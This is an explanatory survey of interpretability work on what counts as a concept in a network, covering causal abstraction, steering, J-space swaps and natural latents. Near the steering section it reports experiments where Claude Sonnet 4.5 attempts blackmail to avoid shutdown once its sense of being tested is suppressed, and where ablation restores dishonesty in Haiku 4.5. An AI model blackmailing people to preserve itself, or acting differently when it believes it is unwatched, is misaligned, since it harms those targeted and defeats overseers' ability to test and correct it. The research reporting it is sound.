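Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm. An algorithm here is a graph of variables, with a rule that gives each variable's value from the ones before it. Suppose the task is to compute (a + b) × c. One algorithm adds first:

S = a + b, output = S × c

An interchange intervention takes a variable's value from the run on one input, the source, and inserts it into the run on another, the base. On the base input (1, 2, 4), S is 3 and the output is 12. On the source input (5, 1, 3), S is 6 and the output is 18. Inserting S = 6 into the base run changes its output to 6 × 4 = 24.

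Now suppose a network has a middle layer with three neurons, which hold a, b and c, and its later layers add the first two numbers and multiply by the third. No neuron holds S. Copying the first neuron from the source run to the base run produces the state (5, 2, 4) and the output 28, which is wrong. But a researcher can first rewrite the state with an invertible map:

φ(a, b, c) = (a + b, b, c)

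The map turns the base state into (3, 2, 4) and the source state into (6, 1, 3). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base state gives (6, 2, 4), and undoing the map puts (4, 2, 4) in the neurons. The later layers then output 24, as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call φ an alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Earlier versions of causal abstraction gave each variable its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues relaxed this to require only that each variable have its own coordinates after φ is applied. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if the two agree under every intervention of this kind, including interventions on several variables at once.

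Nobody can test every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (interventions tested)

If they agree on 930 of 1,000 interventions, the IIA is 93%. For a yes-or-no task, a useless map would score about 50%.

In a real network, φ is unknown. Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. Gradient descent then adjusts φ until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's, and the researcher measures IIA on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues used only linear maps.

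The ten-cell world shows why someone might want more than that. In the cell-by-cell model, a non-linear map can turn a row into the triple (blue location, red location, blue velocity). A researcher can then replace the velocity with one from another run and turn the triple back into a row, which is always one that the world can produce. No linear map allows this, for the same reason that no single displacement could reverse the pair's direction.

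### When the computation happens in the map

Non-linear maps cause a problem of their own, and the arithmetic network is enough to show it. Another algorithm for the same task multiplies first:

P = a × c, Q = b × c, output = P + Q

Inserting P = 15 from the source run into the base run should give 15 + 8 = 23. The network never computes a × c, because its later layers add before they multiply. But consider the map

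φ₂(a, b, c) = (a × c, b × c, c)

which is invertible as long as c isn't zero. The base state becomes (4, 8, 4) and the source state (15, 3, 3). Copying the first coordinate across gives (15, 8, 4), undoing the map gives (3.75, 2, 4), and the network outputs 5.75 × 4 = 23. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the network scores 100% for an algorithm it doesn't follow. The missing multiplication took place in φ₂.

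Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given the following assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, in the sense above:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
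- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Under the second, each state identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables. Under the third, every output is reachable, so the map can also send altered variables to a state that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in some architectures, though language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

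### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their first task, a small network received four vectors and had to judge whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. With non-linear maps, the network's fit to an algorithm that checks each pair separately was nearly perfect in all three layers. The fit got much worse in the third layer with linear maps, so a researcher who used only those might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons apart there. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

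The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps gave perfect IIA for untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

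Not every algorithm was this easy to match. In the first task, an algorithm that starts by copying the first vector stayed at about 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the maps not being powerful enough, since the first vector seems to be recoverable from the network's state.

### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This excludes φ₂, because no linear map turns (a, b, c) into a × c. Linear maps also worked well in the largest Pythia model, where their score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100% throughout. But the restriction assumes that the network stores the variables linearly, so it would miss blue velocity in the cell-by-cell model. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps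 may add something the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis here, but admit they can't justify this formally.

Researchers could also weigh accuracy against complexity. Those who work with probes have debated this tradeoff for years, and have proposed control tasks with random labels, plots of accuracy against complexity, and a preference for probes with short descriptions. All of these assume that a simple map is more likely to reflect the network's own computation. Researchers would still have to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth, because those who work with probes never settled that.

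A stricter test evaluates the map on new kinds of input. In the experiments with Pythia, the training and test sentences shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low, so the perfect scores depended partly on maps that had learned facts about particular names. The test assumes that a map that does the computation itself will fail on the new inputs, but whether it fails depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. Testing on new kinds of input is still the most useful restriction for alignment, because a pointer also has to work in situations that nobody tested.

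### Whether separate features can change separately

IIA measures whether the output changes as one algorithm predicts, but not what happens to concepts that the algorithm leaves out. Mueller and colleagues measured these side effects directly in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The grammar let them control how often two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

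For each concept value, they picked the sparse-autoencoder feature that correlated with it best and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They defined the selectivity of a feature as

selectivity = |change in the target| / (sum of |changes| in the values of other concepts)

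Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the values of the other concepts together moved four times as much as the target. There are seven to nine of these values, so each moved about half as much as the target on average. The most selective features scored above 1, so some concepts were much easier to isolate than others.

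Interference between features doesn't explain these side effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), even when the concepts were highly correlated in training. For example, if steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and steering a science feature raises them by 0.5, steering both raises them by about 2.5. The science feature has this unwanted effect on sentiment even when it is steered alone.

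Additive side effects are at least predictable, so someone who has measured them could in principle cancel them with other features. But these results come from only two small models and four concepts, in text from an artificial grammar. Mueller and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. If so, correlation with a concept was a poor criterion for choosing which feature to steer.

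### The best direction depends on the context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask why one direction works well in some sentences and fails in others. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with the concept. For a small step v in the activations, the change in that probability is approximately

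σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activations into changes in the output scores. The vector r has a 1 for each word associated with the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed with each word weighted by its current probability.

The first factor is capacity, which measures how much the step affects the output. The second is responsiveness, which equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is one half but only about 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand. The third is alignment, which here means only whether the step raises the scores of the concept's words rather than other words.

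They tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Using 16,000 passages of web text, they compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the intervention could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

One example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Adding a direction for "green" at the end of the prompt has an alignment of 0.14, while adding it at the word "green" has an alignment of 0.88. To first order, the earlier intervention changes the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much, although it occurs seven positions earlier.

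Shafran and Geva also calculated the best direction for promoting a concept separately in each context. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. When they moved the best direction from one context to another, it kept only about 10 to 40% of the alignment that the second context's own best direction achieved. (In early layers, the average was slightly below 10%.)

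This makes it hard to treat one fixed direction as a complete pointer for changing a concept. But the measure concerns particular words, and the words that express refusal after "I'm sorry, but" differ from those that express it at the start of a reply. A model could represent refusal the same way in both places and still need a different intervention to produce each word. The result is about controlling the output, which a definition of a concept has to separate from what the model represents.

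### Verbalizable representations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the average over contexts instead, and use it to define a space of concepts. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. A small change to the activations in a middle layer changes the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They calculated the matrix that describes this effect and averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. Multiplying it by W_U, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token, gives

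W_U J_ℓ

which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row is a "J-lens vector". If an activation has a large inner product with the row for "spider", it tends on average to make the model produce "spider", either immediately or later.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors could fill the whole activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of at most k of them, with non-negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less, because only about that many vectors are noticeably active at once. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance.

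To exchange one concept for another, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V, calculate the activation's coordinates c = V⁺h (where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse), and swap the two coordinates:

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the readout although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer matching the alternative 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

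One possible explanation is that the "spider" vector contains some "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step, the animal, took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number.

They also tested whether the J-space has a special role. They built a second representation of each intermediate concept from average activations, without the J-lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through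 the J-space.

The same swap can change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent to match, each in a different prompt. But across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

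The most informative experiment for defining concepts used passages that never named the language they were written in. With a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages. The model evidently has information about the language in at least two forms, one for naming it and reasoning about it and another for writing in it. The concept "Spanish" may therefore have no single location.

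The effects were similarly uneven when the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a wide range of layers. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this division to the one between brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning, and brain activity they are unaware of.

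The J-space is a candidate for a concept space that experiments can identify, but it has clear gaps. A concept without a single-token name has no vector of its own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The readout is only a list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who also don't know whether the first third of the layers really has almost no content in the J-space or the method fails to detect it.

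The method also uses the same list of numbers as both a probe and a displacement, although probes and displacements change differently when the coordinates change. The swaps work, which is evidence that the usual coordinates are suitable for this purpose, but the definition doesn't explain why they are.

### Steering without a formal definition

People can steer models without settling any of this. A common method, which the refusal study also used, adds the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of text. According to Mueller and colleagues, standardized evaluations suggest that simple methods based on labelled examples, like this one, generally do better than sparse autoencoders.

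Shafran and Geva tested what linear probes gain from accounting for causal influence. They restricted the probes to the directions (up to 128) that most affect the model's output, then used them to steer the model. A language model judged the steered text for fluency and expression of the concept. The median score improved over ordinary probes by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the restricted probes often did no better than the simple difference of averages.

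Steering is also limited in which words it can make a model produce. When Shafran and Geva kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the 2.5% most likely. Stronger steering could promote less likely words in some models, but the text deteriorated. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to come more from the context than from the direction.

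In the clearest safety-related example, Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Normally, the model stated that it was being tested in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. After they removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it stated this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

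They found the same kind of dependence in a model they had trained to be more honest. The training had lowered Haiku 4.5's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a benchmark about fabricated software bugs. Removing 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal had no effect on the original model. On a second benchmark, about hidden instructions to deceive users, removing a similar set of vectors undid only part of the improvement.

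Steering can already expose behaviour that ordinary testing misses. It is much less suitable for guaranteeing behaviour, because even the better results typically show success rates of only 60 or 70% on simple questions, and steering could have large side effects on concepts that nobody measured.

### The causal definitions and the seven requirements

| Requirement | Causal abstraction | J-space |
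|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A variable in a causal graph and a map from network states to it | One vector per token; concepts combine as short sums |
| Reading | Apply the map and read the variable | Inner product with the token's vector |
| Changing | Part of the definition, but only for variables in the chosen algorithm | Swaps often work, but some concepts resist them |
| Sameness | Fails if the map can be arbitrarily complex | Each vector belongs to a token, but an activation can have several decompositions |
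| Translation | Starts from a human algorithm and looks for its variables in the network | Mostly limited to concepts with a one-token name |
| Reference | Connects variables to inputs and outputs only | Connects vectors to words only |
| Tolerance | Gives a score for partial matches, but no guarantee that goes with it | Few guarantees |

Causal abstraction can express relations that the J-space can't. An algorithm can have separate variables for who overrules and who gets overruled, and interchange interventions can test whether a network represents them separately. In the J-space, "the user overrules the assistant" and "the assistant overrules the user" may give the same list of words.

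Causal abstraction can also return "no match", which none of the geometric definitions could do, but only if the map is restricted. Suppose someone proposes an algorithm that computes the right answers using a made-up variable, such as a ghost's mood. An unrestricted map will match that variable to something in any network that meets the theorem's assumptions. If the map is simple and is tested on new inputs, the score should be low, which is evidence that the network has no such concept.

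Neither definition determines what a variable refers to in the world. On inputs where "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" agree, both variables predict the same answer after a swap, so IIA can't show which one the network has. Telling them apart requires cases where a thief has fooled the camera, labelled by someone who knows the diamond is gone.

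## Natural latents: when one agent's concept can be computed from another's

The geometric and causal definitions describe the concepts of one network. They give no reason to expect that a person's concept has a counterpart in that network. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem in *Natural Latents* (September 2025) and ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's latent variables, without knowing which ones that agent uses.

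Work on natural latents grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the slides for the Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. The temperature of a gas is one such summary. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme, and lists retargeting an AI's search as one of its intended uses.

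### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two photographs of the same street. Alice's model gives each pair of values the same probability as Bob's does, but the two models use different latent variables to explain the data.

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

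The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another.

A latent is redundant if each observation alone is enough to recover it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, insofar as any patch reveals the colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It is redundant because any reasonably large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and it is a mediator because the molecules in chunks that are far apart are almost independent given the temperature.

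Since the conditions rarely hold exactly, Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is

D_KL( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) )

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution approximates the first. Here it equals the information that X₁ still provides about X₂ to someone who knows Λ. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), which measure how uncertain someone remains about Λ, on average, after seeing only one observation. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

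### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Suppose that M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that R is redundant across them. Then R is a function of M:

1. Because R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Given any particular value m of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. Both of these are R, so R is independent of itself given M = m.
4. If p is the probability that R has some value r, then p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each m.

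The approximate version is

H(R | M) ≤ (mediation error of M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorem by manipulating graphs, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses information theory. One information-theoretic argument starts with someone who knows M and then sees X₁. Their remaining uncertainty about R is at most H(R | X₁). The information they gained about R from X₁ is at most the information they gained about X₂, which is the mediation error, plus the uncertainty about R that remains given X₂, which is H(R | X₂).

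Any mediator therefore determines a natural latent, and a natural latent determines any redundant variable. This means two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling.

In the ten-cell world, let X₁ and X₂ be recordings of 16 rows each, made at different times. The circles move by fixed rules, so either recording determines the complete state at the starting moment, including blue velocity. Blue velocity at that moment is therefore redundant, and any model whose latent mediates between the recordings must determine it. This guarantees that a function like f₂ exists for the cell-by-cell model. The guarantee doesn't apply to a model that stores only the current display, because both recordings can depend on a direction that the display doesn't determine, and so the model's latent doesn't mediate between them.

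### Why other latents come without a guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's other theorem is about what Alice needs for a guarantee that holds whatever latent Bob uses. They assume that both agents' latents mediate. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the previous theorem gives her that guarantee.

Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it satisfies redundancy. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, since someone who already knows X₁ has nothing left to learn from it. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent would have to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the definition of redundancy, so her latent must be natural.

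A Bob who uses raw data as his latent is an extreme case. Real agents compress what they see, so a concept that isn't natural may still translate well between them.

The guarantee is also limited because it establishes only that a function exists. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which mediates just as well as X₁. Alice's concept would be a function of that latent, but nobody could compute it in practice without the key. Causal abstraction had a similar problem, because one could find almost any algorithm in a network by using a sufficiently complicated map.

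### Two small cases

Let S, A and B be independent fair bits, with X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B). S is a natural latent. It is redundant because it is the first entry of each observation, and it mediates because A and B are independent given S. If Alice used (S, A) as her latent, it would mediate but wouldn't be redundant. If Bob used (S, B), he would know nothing about A, so he would have a full bit of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

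Now let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of values can occur, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) can hold every time only if both functions always return the same constant. But a constant doesn't mediate between two correlated bits, so no exact natural latent exists. The uncertainty about whether the bits agree is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

and the remaining 0.531 bits are information that each observation carries about the other. The candidates have these errors:

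| Latent | Mediation error | H(Λ given X₁) | H(Λ given X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A hidden fair bit that each observation copies with a 5.3% chance of error | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

A scientist might posit the hidden bit as a common cause, but neither observation fully reveals it. Harwood notes in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a latent computed from the two observations has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). Both limits are 0.469 bits here, and using X₁ as the latent gives an error equal to one of them. If the two observations agreed 99% of the time, that error would be only 0.081 bits.

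### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then flips the coin another 1,000 times and takes the median of those flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt for only about 6% of coins, and for those the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

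Wentworth and Lorell's bound allows for this error twice, so under it the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so tracking the errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent over two batches of rolls. But no finite number of rolls or flips can determine a real number exactly, so a bias can't be redundant in the sense defined above. A weaker condition is that each batch should reveal almost everything about the bias that both batches reveal together. Even this condition holds only with a noticeable error for Carol's coin. Doubling the data narrows an estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, which adds about half a bit of information however large the batches are, and one batch of 1,000 flips provides only about 4.4 bits.

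### Where the assumptions are doubtful

Alice and Bob have to agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, although they can disagree about everything else. Near-agreement isn't enough, although Wentworth and Lorell wanted it to be. Their *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample, which is roughly as follows. X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice thinks that X₂ is a copy of X₁, except for one chance in 2⁵⁰ that the strings are independent. Bob thinks that they are independent, except for one chance in 2⁵⁰ that X₂ is a copy.

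X₁ is almost a natural latent for Alice, with an error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits, and a constant is almost a natural latent for Bob. The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

A commenter under *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubts that two agents trained on somewhat different data would ever differ in this way. The doubt seems reasonable for situations both agents have seen, because a single pair of matching strings would convince Bob that copying occurs, but they could keep disagreeing about situations neither has seen.

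Alice and Bob also have to divide the data into observations in the same way. In the first small case, the data consist of four bits: two copies of S, plus A and B. Alice puts one copy of S in each observation. Suppose Bob puts both copies in one observation, and A and B in the other. His two observations are independent, so a constant is a natural latent for him and he doesn't need S.

Finally, a natural latent has to exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate ones wherever a system preserves some information over time and scrambles the rest.

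It is much less clear that the concepts needed for alignment are natural latents. Take "what the user intends", with the two halves of a conversation as X₁ and X₂. If the user mentions the date of a booking in only one half, the other half doesn't reveal it, so redundancy fails. The halves also share the user's language, vocabulary and mood, so anything that mediates between them has to include those as well.

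Alice can partly avoid this problem by requiring her concept only to be redundant, not to mediate, because any mediator Bob uses still determines a redundant concept. But redundancy alone doesn't distinguish useful concepts from arbitrary ones. The natural latent over the two ten-cell recordings is the complete state. Blue velocity is redundant because it is a function of that state, but the same is true of "the pair is moving right while the red circle is in an even-numbered cell". Natural latents therefore identify one large bundle of information without dividing it into concepts. The theory of condensation addresses that task by splitting latents into smaller pieces.

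### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed an earlier version of Wentworth's research. He shares the hope that even a superintelligence would need something like our concepts of "tree" and "window", though less strictly than it needs the concept of energy to make predictions about a gas. Predicting the velocity of one gas particle a long time from now requires either a near-perfect simulation or the average energy of the gas, so a superintelligence that can't do the simulation has to use something like energy.

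Soares didn't think Wentworth's mathematics supported this. The theorem he examined defined abstractions as the information that remains after repeatedly resampling each variable given all the others. As far as he could tell, it worked only for infinitely many variables, and he found an example in which the infinite case wasn't the limit of the finite ones. He considered this limitation fatal because there are only finitely many windows, though he thought it might be repairable.

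Another result that Wentworth relied on assumes that a small summary captures all the information in the data about the underlying parameters. Soares thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, because the hard question is why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap he had been overlooking. Soares also complained that Wentworth's claims in English regularly went beyond what he had proved.

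Natural latents resolve the complaint about infinity, because the theorems hold for two observations and come with explicit error bounds. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The theorems still assume that a natural latent exists, so they don't explain why small summaries exist.

Soares had another doubt, which also applies to the new theory. He expects that a notion loose enough to include windows will include very many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which ones it pays attention to. One possible reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and agents will tend to share these. This is plausible for temperature or "tree", but less so for human values, which take up a very small part of the world.

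### A failed proof and its replacement

Researchers also use a looser definition, under which a latent is natural if each of Λ, X₁ and X₂ mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell call this a stochastic natural latent, because it can contain irrelevant noise, and they call the stricter kind a deterministic natural latent. For example, a natural latent with an independent coin flip appended still meets the looser definition, although neither observation determines the flip.

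The looser definition is easier to test on data, while the stricter one gives cleaner theorems. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind with errors not much larger. In August 2025, they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof. Wentworth and Lorell, who had relied on this result to justify using only the stricter definition, updated the forum version of *Natural Latents* to say that the problem was still open. The two theorems about translation don't depend on the conjecture.

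In October 2025, Lorell repaired one step by measuring errors with a different divergence. In August 2026, he published a full proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. He had produced it with language models, and it shows that the stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. The proof also worked for another researcher's independent formalization of the conjecture. Within weeks, people using AI models had lowered the bound to 96 and extended the result to more than two observations. The true factor seems to be at least 1.948, so the bound could still fall a lot.

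For now, the result is more useful in theory than in practice. A total error of 0.001 bits under the looser definition guarantees a stricter latent with a total error of at most 0.096 bits. But the bias of Carol's coin has a total error of about one bit, so the bound is about 96 bits, which is useless because even a constant has an error of only about 3.9 bits. Nobody has written a readable version of the proof, so it offers little insight into why the conjecture is true.

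### Whether trained models converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic representation hypothesis as evidence that agents end up with similar concepts. The hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024, is that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

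A researcher can compare an image model with a language model by giving the image model pictures and the language model their captions. For each picture and its caption, the researcher lists the nearest neighbours in each model's activation space and counts how many are on both lists. By measures like this, better models tend to have more similar representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

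Part of the trend is an artefact, because similarity scores can rise with model size, or when researchers search more layers for the best match, even if the models aren't more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by using permutations to estimate the scores expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the trend with size largely disappeared for three measures of overall similarity, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), but remained for measures of shared neighbours.

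Two models can give each item the same nearest neighbour even when the distances between items differ. Suppose one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third item is 2 away from its neighbour in the first model and 29 away in the second.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when it is applied to the best match over many layers. They conclude that whether the overall structure converges is still an open question. They also point out that the hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, while overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest forms.

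*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The similarity between the trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes this similarity to shared architecture and data. The comparison shows that a high CKA alone isn't evidence of shared concepts. It doesn't establish that the trained models share nothing meaningful, because training could have replaced one kind of similarity with another.

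Convergence can also come from the training method. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof for simplified networks with only linear layers. When stochastic gradient descent trains two such networks on different data, every pair of layers ends up with the same representation up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, so good predictions alone can't explain the match. They also identify at least six ways the result can fail.

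*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest hypothesis, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This is closer to what *Natural Latents* requires, and it would be enough for pointing at human concepts. Most of the models in these studies learned from text and pictures made by people, so they had ample opportunity to learn human concepts. Agents that learn mainly by acting might be different. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

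None of these studies tests for natural latents directly. Two models could have very similar neighbours on average and still differ on one rare but important distinction. They could also have the same natural latent but store it so differently that every similarity score is low.

### How natural latents meet the seven requirements

| Requirement | What natural latents provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
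| Carrier | A random variable in a probabilistic model | A way to divide it into concepts and combine them |
| Reading | Functions that compute it from either observation | A practical way to find it in a network's activations |
| Changing | Nothing | Any account of interventions |
| Sameness | Uniqueness up to relabelling, for given observations | A full account of sameness across different observations |
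| Translation | A guarantee for any agent whose latent mediates | A guarantee for agents whose predictions differ |
| Reference | A link to several pieces of evidence at once | A link to the world behind the evidence |
| Tolerance | Explicit bounds on errors in mediation and redundancy | A bound that survives tiny mixtures |

Natural latents do better on translation and sameness than any of the geometric or causal definitions, but they don't fully account for sameness. The redness of a marker may be natural over parts of the marker, and the redness of a car over parts of the car. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what makes them the same redness, which motivated the theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*. The theorem is that a suitably robust latent over a mixture of situations is also natural in each of them. So if one variable is a suitably robust latent over a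 mixture of markers and cars, it can count as the redness of both.

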